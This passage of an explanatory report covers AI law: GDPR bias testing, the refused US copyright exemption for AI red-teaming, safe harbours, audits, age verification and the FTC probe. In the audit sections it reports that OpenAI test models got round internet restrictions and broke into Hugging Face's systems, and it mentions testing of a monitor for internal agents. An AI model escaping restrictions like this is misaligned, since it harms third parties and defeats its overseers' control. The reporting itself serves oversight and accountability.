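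Supporters of the package point to its economic benefits. In White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne says he expects it to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". His colleague Helen McEntee promised that privacy standards would stay high. The Council made one large concession to critics by keeping the existing definition of personal data. The EDPS had warned that the Commission's version would "significantly narrow" that definition. The digital rights network EDRi had welcomed the concession when it appeared in an early draft, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By contrast, the Swedish employers' group Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification.

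Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text.

### Joint guidance on the two laws

The EDPB and the Commission's AI Office are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together (EDPB, *109th Plenary meeting*). In March 2026 an EU official said that the two bodies would not wait for the amendments and would include practical examples (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June, the IAPP still expected a first draft "soon".

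Article 4a leaves at least two points for the guidelines to clarify. It doesn't say when a bias counts as corrected, although the lender must delete its data at that point. It also doesn't define the "other parties" who may not have access. A contractor who works on the lender's instructions is not a "third party" under the GDPR, but could still be an "other party" under Article 4a. On a strict reading, the lender could not let an outside auditor check its results against the original data.

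### Testing without recording ethnicity

A company must consider other data before it uses the exception. The cheapest option is to test the model on made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which requires no real person's ethnicity data. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested language models that rank CVs this way, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. But this method detects only the effect of the name, so it would miss any bias that comes from the lender's model reacting to postcodes.

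Another option is to infer ethnicity. American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about race but generally may not ask other applicants, so analysts often estimate it by combining how common the applicant's surname is in each group with the make-up of their neighbourhood. These estimates can be checked against mortgage records, which include race. In a 2014 study for a lenders' association, Baines and Courchane counted borrowers as Black only if the method gave a probability of at least 80%, which identified just 24% of the Black borrowers.

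Errors like these can hide a gap. Suppose a tool wrongly places 20% of the lender's smaller group in the larger one, and 10% of the larger group in the smaller one. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan, then:

measured gap = true gap × (*p* + *q* − 1)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of people labelled as each group who really belong to it. They are 93% and 73%, so the lender would measure a gap of about 16 points instead of 24. The lender could correct the figure if it knew *p* and *q*, but to learn them it would need to know some people's real ethnicity.

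The measured gap can also be too large when mistakes in guessing people's groups are related to who gets a loan. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) found this in mortgage data when they used a cut-off to assign people to groups. The guesses are most certain for people in segregated neighbourhoods, who may be poorer than other members of their group and more likely to be turned down.

Inferring sensitive traits instead of collecting them doesn't avoid Article 9 either. In 2022 the EU's top court ruled that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation is special category data. By the same logic, a file of guessed ethnicities needs an exception too.

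A trusted third party can give more accurate results if it already has the sensitive data. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had used an algorithm to help choose students for fraud checks, and did not record their migration background. In 2024 the national statistics office supplied totals for each group, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit found that DUO had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background. A lender could likewise send its decisions to a statistics office and get back only the approval rates for each ethnic group, without ever receiving the ethnicity data itself. National law would have to allow the office to match the records. In a country like France, whose constitutional court has restricted ethnic statistics, the office may not have the ethnicity data it would need.

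Encrypted computation can produce the same totals without anyone holding a list of ethnicities. Each applicant's device turns the answer into a number, 1 for the smaller group and 0 for the larger, and splits it into two numbers that each look random on their own. For a 1, it might send 73,104 to the lender and 26,897 to a university. These add up to 100,001, and the system drops every full 100,000, leaving 1. The lender and the university each add up their numbers for the approved applicants. When they combine the two sums in the same way, they get 1,050, the number of people approved in the smaller group. Repeating this for all applicants gives 2,500, the number of people in the smaller group who applied, so the group's approval rate is 42%.

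The calculation adds no error, so any inaccuracy comes from people who lie or don't answer. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus et al., 2018) showed that a company can also train a model to meet a fairness target this way. In 2022 Instagram began using a similar system to study fairness among American users. It offered them an optional survey on race and split the encrypted answers among outside institutions. In the EU, a lender would first need to know whether the university's random-looking numbers count as sensitive data that another party has received. If they do, Article 4a would forbid the arrangement, even though it exposes less about applicants than an ordinary file on the lender's own computers.

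## Testing a model without its maker's permission: the refused US copyright exemption

A lender can freely test its own scoring model for bias, but a researcher testing ChatGPT or Claude for the same bias is a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose terms restrict testing. Copyright law and computer crime law may create further risks. In 2023 researchers asked the US government for an exemption from one part of copyright law so that they could test AI systems without fear of a lawsuit. The government refused in October 2024, mainly because the US Copyright Office concluded that this part of the law was not what hindered their testing.

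### What an outside tester risks

The most likely penalty for testing a model without permission is a closed account. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids it without the company's authorisation. But testers have to try to bypass those measures to find out whether they work. A company can close a tester's account without going to court, and the tester then can't finish the study.

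The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* describes two such cases. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator was reproducing other people's work. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. A research team left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main study, partly because repeated tests led to suspensions.

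The copyright risk comes from section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It generally bans circumvention, or getting around the technical measures that control who can use a copyrighted work (Federal Register, 2024). Breaking the encryption on a DVD is the classic example. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court treated every test prompt as a separate act, researchers could owe at least $1 million for a study with 5,000 prompts.

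The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is entitled to open a file does not break the Act by opening it for a forbidden purpose, so breaching a chatbot's terms is unlikely to be a crime in itself. A tester who carries on after a ban is in a weaker position, because in 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

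In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy covers tests for security flaws, so it may not protect a researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives women worse financial advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

### The petition

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already protects good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a similar one for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, supported the request, as did an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics. These supporters wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness"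 research more broadly, including research on sexual images, impersonation and copyright infringement.

The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May.

Film and software groups opposed the petition. The organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs argued that a broad exemption might let people break copy protection on televisions and disc players, because manufacturers were putting AI into those devices. They also argued that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

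To win an exemption, petitioners must show that section 1201 is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years. The Register found that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she considered each obstacle the researchers had described and found that section 1201 probably did not apply to the research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency the Copyright Office must consult, agreed with her on all but one point.

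| Obstacle | Why the Register thought section 1201 did not apply | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bans | Someone who logs in with valid details has not bypassed the login, even if the terms forbid opening the account | Agreed |
| Limits on the number of requests | The limits make users wait, but do not require a password or anything similar for access | Agreed |
| Safety filters and safety training | The system processes a prompt designed to get a forbidden answer in the same way as any other prompt | Disagreed where a tester gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions |

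Hacking into the login system could break section 1201, but the researchers had not asked to do that.

The Register also doubted that an exemption would help, because a company could still close a tester's account. The researchers had given examples of bans, but none of anyone abandoning a study because of section 1201. She also thought an exemption could do harm by implying that similar testing outside its terms was illegal.

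NTIA supported an exemption for trustworthiness research. Academics had said that section 1201 discouraged their research. The Register called their statements vague, but NTIA gave them more weight. NTIA also noted that violating a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201.

She was right that an exemption would not have stopped the bans. Her demand for examples was hard to meet, because a researcher whose university lawyer advises against a study usually picks another topic. The petitioners could still have surveyed researchers or collected such advice.

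### What the refusal changed

Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning behind the refusal good news, because the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201.

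A researcher threatened with a lawsuit could cite the Register's analysis, but judges don't have to follow it. She based it on what she called a thin record and, on the question of accounts, on lower-court rulings that did not all agree. Her analysis covers only services that run on a company's own computers. Researchers who download a model can test it without an account, and the U.S. Copyright Office cited a paper that found independent testing was concentrated on Meta's downloadable models for this reason.

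The Register invited researchers to apply again if they could show that section 1201 itself was harming their work, and suggested that Congress might wish to act. Petitions for the next round were due by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), and the Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027.

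The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes the security research exemption. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. Security researchers can therefore expect protection until October 2030. Any new petition for AI trustworthiness research would need better evidence than the last one, such as a letter from an AI company threatening to sue under section 1201.

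### The proposed safe harbour

An AI company can remove most of these risks itself by promising not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes both protections, calling the first a legal safe harbour and the second a technical safe harbour. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

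The technical part is harder to provide, because a researcher and an attacker can send the same prompts. The classifiers that detect misuse will flag both, and if a company accepted everyone's word, attackers could simply claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers in advance. Vetting by the company itself would be simpler, but the company could then turn down its critics. Instead of vetting in advance, a company could set up a fair and transparent appeals process for suspended accounts.

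*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same people, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, company programmes that accept reports about any kind of flaw, and a centre that passes each report to every developer affected. The centre matters because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

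### What the companies promise

OpenAI responded to a draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic research on model safety. Anthropic promises not to sue people who report security flaws under its disclosure policy. In August 2024 it also offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for finding serious weaknesses in its safeguards. Google launched a reward programme for reporting AI flaws in October 2025, but it mainly covers security problems, and Google asks people to report harmful answers through the product's feedback button.

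These promises cover security flaws more reliably than bias or bad medical advice, and they mostly address lawsuits, although account bans are the more common problem. A company may also decide for itself whether its promise applies. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic and Meta reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Reward programmes often require participants to keep their findings confidential. This is reasonable until the company has fixed the flaw, but it can also hide a flaw that the company never fixes.

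A promise also binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that a model's developer may welcome testing while a business that runs the model on its own platform does not. A researcher who tests a bank's chatbot could therefore have OpenAI's permission and still face a claim from the bank.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt for their own AI systems. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith research, promises not to take legal action and waives conflicting terms of use. If enough companies adopted the same text, researchers would no longer have to compare a dozen policies before starting a study.

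*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers and policymakers to create targeted safe harbours that protect only researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. It also argues that the rules should avoid a "liability gap". An auditor who carelessly leaked users' chats, for example, should still be held responsible, even if the audit was well meant.

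### What invited auditors need to see

Auditors invited by the company don't have to worry about bans or lawsuits over access, but they depend on the company for everything they see. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor may need access to a model's internals, records of how the company trained it and made safety decisions, and interviews with staff. An audit that covers only the finished product would miss the risks from models the company uses internally.

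They define four levels of assurance. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two infeasible at present, for both technical and organisational reasons. The first level matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

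More access is not always the best way to improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the internals of the model under test.

| Task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
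| Detect whether a developer has swapped a model's real answer for another one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers, especially the early ones |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to a single internal layer; more queries and a larger network helped modestly |

The first task resembles the lender's problem. In that kind of audit, a company that won't reveal its model's internals could allow many more queries instead. More queries wouldn't be enough in the second task, because an auditor who suspects the company of faking results needs to see inside the model. Most of the models tested were tiny, so a regulator can't use the results to work out how many queries would replace a given amount of access to a leading model.

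### Auditors inside the company

An auditor can also work in the company's offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

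The second visit followed an accident during internal testing at OpenAI, in which models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July and August, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Goyal and colleagues call this the only outside investigation of the incident. The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The three researchers could not read all the material themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

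Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Under their proposal, a company that refused an auditor's request for information would have to explain why. It could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the auditor would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. OpenAI's right to remove anything non-public was much broader.

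### How privacy and confidentiality limit an audit

An auditor could estimate how often a company's reviewers misjudge flagged chats, to within about five percentage points, from a random sample of 400. But if 98% of flagged chats are innocent, as in the earlier example of a service with a million chats a day, the auditor would read about 390 innocent people's conversations. Data minimisation favours giving the auditor a sample of this size, with names removed first, over access to the whole archive.

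In Europe the company also needs a legal ground for showing the chats to the auditor. If a statute requires the audit, legal obligation can serve as that ground. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators, but it is voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but an American statute does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. AI companies will therefore usually have to rely on legitimate interests.

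Under the GDPR, a contractor who handles data only on the company's instructions is a "processor", and the company remains mainly responsible. A good auditor independently decides what to examine and how, so it may count as a "controller" with its own duties to the people in the chats. Customer contracts also limit audits, because a business customer with zero data retention has no stored chats for an auditor to check.

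Companies also have their own secrets to protect, and an auditor working on site may come across plans for the next model by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting auditors, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also argue that on-site work can protect sensitive systems better than remote access, because the company can control the room and the computers.

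Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another option is for an AI model to summarise or analyse information that the company can't share directly. This could also protect users, because the auditor would get statistics about their chats without reading them. But the auditor would have to trust the summaries, and the investigators at OpenAI had good reason not to trust their AI agents completely.

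An audit can also create evidence for a lawsuit. If an auditor writes that a company ignored a warning, a court may order the company or the auditor to hand over the notes. A contract can require the auditor to tell the company about such an order, but it can't override it. This risk deters companies from inviting auditors in, and it especially discourages detailed written findings, which are the most useful part of an audit.

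### When the test itself is a crime

A company's permission does not make it legal to test whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material where creating such images is a crime. US federal law has no exception for safety testing, and in Britain a tester who succeeded would have committed the offence of making an indecent image of a child. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence that their safeguards work, and may learn of a failure only after an offender has exploited it.

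In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material under strict conditions. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill became law in 2026, but it leaves the details to regulations, and no tester is protected until ministers have made those regulations and authorised that tester.

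Testing under the scheme is voluntary. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that it should be compulsory, because otherwise the least careful developers can decline. The scheme also can't protect anyone from another country's laws. An authorised British tester who found a flaw in an American company's model could describe it to the company, but sending the images as proof could expose both to prosecution in the United States.

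## Checking users' ages to protect children

A chatbot company that wants to give children a safer product must first learn something about every user's age to find out which users are children. The most reliable checks use a face or an identity document. But privacy law restricts collecting this data from young children, and a company often can't tell which users are young children until it has done the check.

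### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI doesn't ask most users for ID. Its *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation as a signal. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may be moved to the teen version after months of ordinary use.

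That version, ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026. It reduces graphic violence and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model also should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours and get alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the chats.

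An adult whom the system has mistaken for a teenager can stay in the teen version or prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI never receives the images, but it does receive a date of birth or an estimated age, although confirmation that the user is over 18 would be enough to lift the restrictions. After the check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Users can also email OpenAI to object to the prediction, but only the check is certain to stop it.

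Neither OpenAI's help page nor its launch announcement gives an error rate. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. At times, the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that rate would mean 12 million children classed as adults. The report was about a planned mode for erotic chats, which OpenAI postponed indefinitely in March 2026.

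No comparable figure exists for adults, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in teen mode who saw the check as an invasion of privacy. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users and misjudged 2% of them, 16 million people would have to either accept a restricted product or submit a selfie. OpenAI can identify more children by treating doubtful cases as minors, but it would then ask more adults for identity data.

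*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by the American child-safety group Common Sense Media, points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. Detecting teenagers correctly also achieves little if the teen version doesn't work. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the promised guardrails failed in the group's own tests.

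Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, adopted a stricter policy in November 2025 by banning under-18s from open-ended conversations. It too combines its own age-estimating model with checks by Persona. An adult mistaken for a minor loses access to the main product, not just a few topics, and so has a stronger reason to hand over an identity document.

### COPPA and the FTC's promise

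The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. It covers services directed to them, and other services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. These services must notify parents and get verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose the data. The FTC's COPPA rule treats a photo of a child as personal data, and in 2025 the FTC added biometric and government identifiers. A selfie taken to check a user's age might therefore need a parent's consent if the user is under 13. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) notes that the purpose of age-checking tools is to avoid collecting young children's data unlawfully.

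In February 2026 the FTC suspended this barrier without removing it. The FTC's *COPPA* enforcement statement promises not to pursue general-audience services that collect data without parental consent solely to determine age. The promise extends to services that are partly aimed at children, but not to those aimed mainly at children, which must treat every user as a child anyway. A company has to meet six conditions:

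- use the data for nothing but the age check;
- delete it promptly afterwards;
- share it only with contractors that can protect it and that promise in writing to do so, to use it for nothing else and to delete it;
- explain the collection in its privacy policy;
- keep the data reasonably secure;
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate.

The FTC did not set a numerical accuracy threshold, so it is unclear whether a system that misses 12% of minors would qualify. The FTC can withdraw its promise, and the promise does not bind state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA. The FTC plans to review the rule itself.

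An age check can also create new duties. If it identifies a user as 11, the company has actual knowledge that the user is under 13 and needs a parent's consent for the rest of that child's data. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* said this "puts companies in a bind", because adopting age checks increases a company's legal risk unless the rest of its COPPA compliance is in order. As OpenAI describes it, ChatGPT's age prediction separates users at 18, not 13. That suits a product with one set of protections for all teenagers, but a prediction of "under 18" doesn't give OpenAI actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

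### California's chatbot laws

California's first law on companion chatbots created a similar incentive not to find out users' ages, because a company that never checked could avoid most of the law's extra duties towards minors. The law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), applied these duties to users a company knew to be minors. One duty was to remind them every three hours to take a break, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

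California changed this with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. A company must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). These include time limits and built-in mental health resources, and the company must alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version, according to a California Legislature committee analysis.

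Adam's Law lets companies treat every user as a minor instead of collecting birth dates, so it doesn't directly conflict with COPPA. But few adults would pay for a chatbot that limits how long they can talk to it, so most companies will probably check ages.

The duty to alert parents requires even more data, because the company has to know who a child's parents are and how to reach them. An alert could save a suicidal teenager's life, but it could also endanger one who is afraid of a violent father.

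California has a less intrusive way to check. Under its Digital Age Assurance Act, developers must request an age signal from the operating system or app store, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. Whoever sets up the phone enters an age, and the app receives only a range, such as 13 to 15. Users don't have to upload a passport, but no one verifies the age entered. Under the Act, a developer that receives the signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. Because the lowest range is under 13, a company that requests the signal can no longer avoid learning which accounts belong to younger children. COPPA's consent rule would probably then apply to those accounts.

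### Children's data under the GDPR

In the EU, Article 8 of the GDPR applies when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent to process their data. Children can consent for themselves from age 16, though countries can lower this to as young as 13. Below that age a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. The rule doesn't apply to a company that relies on legitimate interests instead, but its interests must outweigh the child's, which the GDPR treats as especially important.

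The GDPR can push a company to check ages while limiting how it does so. In 2023 Italy's data protection regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT, partly because it had no age check. In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board said that age checks should be as unintrusive as possible and should not give companies new ways to profile or track people. ChatGPT's age predictions fit this advice poorly because, although they spare most people from showing ID, OpenAI makes them by profiling everyone's behaviour.

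### Three ways to check an age

| Method | Accuracy | What somebody stores | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading an ID | High if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | Images of the document and often the face, until deletion | The checking company, its contractors, thieves |
| Estimating age from a face | Off by a few years on average | Possibly nothing after the estimate | A company that keeps the photos to recognise people or train software |
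| Proving only that the user is over a threshold | As good as the original ID check, if nobody lends out their phone | The service keeps a "yes"; the issuer keeps its own records | An issuer that tracks where people use the proof, if the design allows it |

An ID document gives an exact birth date, but a teenager can upload a parent's licence. Persona therefore compares the photo on the ID with a selfie. This catches more borrowed documents but requires more data.

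Face estimation doesn't need a name. NIST, the US standards agency, tested six programs in 2024, and on photos from visa applications the most accurate was off by about 3.1 years on average. If such errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation *σ* is about 3.9 years, and the software judges this share of people to be over a threshold:

share judged over the threshold = 1 − Φ((threshold − true age) / *σ*)

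If a service uses face estimation with a threshold of 18, about 30% of 16-year-olds would pass as adults. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts that to 1%, but about 90% of 20-year-olds would then fail and have to show ID, so the service ends up collecting documents from young adults. Companies can run the software on the user's phone so that the picture never leaves it, but people can fool the software. In July 2025, users in Britain got past Discord's face check with pictures of a video game character.

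Threshold proofs separate the organisation that knows who someone is from the one that needs to know whether they are an adult. One way to do this is a blind signature. Suppose a bank that already knows its customer is over 18 publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

1. The customer's phone picks a random token, 17, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, divides by 33 and sends the bank the remainder, 4.
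2. The bank signs by calculating 4⁷ = 16,384, dividing by 33 and returning the remainder, 16.
3. The phone removes the disguise by dividing 16 by 2, which leaves 8. It gives the chatbot company the token, 17, and the signature, 8.
4. The company calculates 8³ = 512 and divides by 33. The remainder is 17, which matches the token, so the bank must have signed it.

The company learns that the bank vouches for this user's age, but not the user's name or birth date. The bank saw only 4 and 16, so it can't recognise 17 and 8 even if the company shows it those numbers. Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a phone prove that it holds a signed ID with an early enough birth date without revealing anything else on the ID. The European Commission published a prototype app for anonymous age proofs in July 2025.

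These methods can't stop an adult from lending a phone to a 15-year-old or selling tokens, and the anonymity makes the seller hard to trace. They also exclude adults who have no ID or no smartphone.

### Whether deleting the data is enough

Child-safety groups argue that asking users for their birth date protects almost nobody. The FTC's statement quotes Common Sense Media, which calls that method "very easy to circumvent". Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it. Adam's parents said in a press release from Senator Padilla's office that companies had "unleashed" companion chatbots on children without adequate protections. A few minutes of inconvenience for an adult is minor compared with such a death.

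Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that a service has to check everyone to find the minors, and that adults can no longer use it anonymously. Lecher reported that the foundation also opposed California's separate restrictions on social media for under-16s, saying they would cut children off from "essential information and experiences". People ask chatbots about abortion, debt and their sexuality, so linking a verified identity to a chatbot account could do more harm than linking one to a film-streaming account.

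OpenAI responds to some of these concerns by saying that Persona deletes the images. If 100,000 people a day uploaded a document, a seven-day limit would leave at most 700,000 people's documents exposed to a thief at any one time, compared with 36.5 million after a year without deletion. However, a thief who stays in the system unnoticed can still copy each document as it arrives.

Deletion also has to cover every copy. In October 2025 Discord announced that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a customer-service contractor. The users had sent these photos to appeal age decisions. Discord had told users that its main age-check system deleted their images, but that policy did not cover the copies in support tickets. Adults misjudged as minors have to send documents when they appeal, so a company should set its strictest deletion rules for appeals.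 A court can also suspend deletion, as the judge in the New York Times case did with ChatGPT conversations.

Deleting the images doesn't restore users' anonymity or help adults who have no ID. After Persona erases a passport photo, OpenAI may still have the user's verified birth date alongside years of private conversations. Threshold proofs deal with these risks better because the chatbot company never receives anything that identifies the user. If a regulator wants evidence of the check, the company can keep a record of the date, method and result. Persona's seven-day limit makes no difference to most ChatGPT users, because they never upload anything to Persona and OpenAI estimates their ages from how they use the service.

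## Safety claims and safety changes under consumer law: the FTC investigation

The FTC relaxed its enforcement of children's privacy law in February 2026 so that companies could check users' ages. That summer it began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which can cover both claims about safety and changes to a model that people already use.

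### The subpoenas and the companies' response

The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, the non-profit whose staff have tested systems inside OpenAI and Anthropic. METR sells no chatbot, so the FTC may mainly want to know what METR's evaluators saw.

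On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that lets the agency gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That combination suggests the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more.

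On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Neither company answered Axios's questions when the investigation became public. Anthropic has since told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. It also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of frightening Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

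### When a company weakens a safety promise

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not, a change that The Next Web attributes to competition. The FTC has not said that it is examining this change, but the case is useful for working out how far consumer law reaches.

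To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a claim was misleading and material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually deceived, as the media policy group Free Press (2026) noted in a comment to the agency. It also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Openly withdrawing a promise does not make the original promise deceptive. It would have been deceptive if Anthropic had never intended to keep it or had continued advertising it after February. A company could also stop following its policy months before publishing the change. Customers could not detect that, but the documents the FTC has demanded might reveal it.

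Materiality is harder to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. But a student who pays $20 a month for help with essays probably didn't choose Claude because of a promise about how Anthropic would train future models, though a bank that wanted a cautious supplier might have. The FTC could survey customers to find out.

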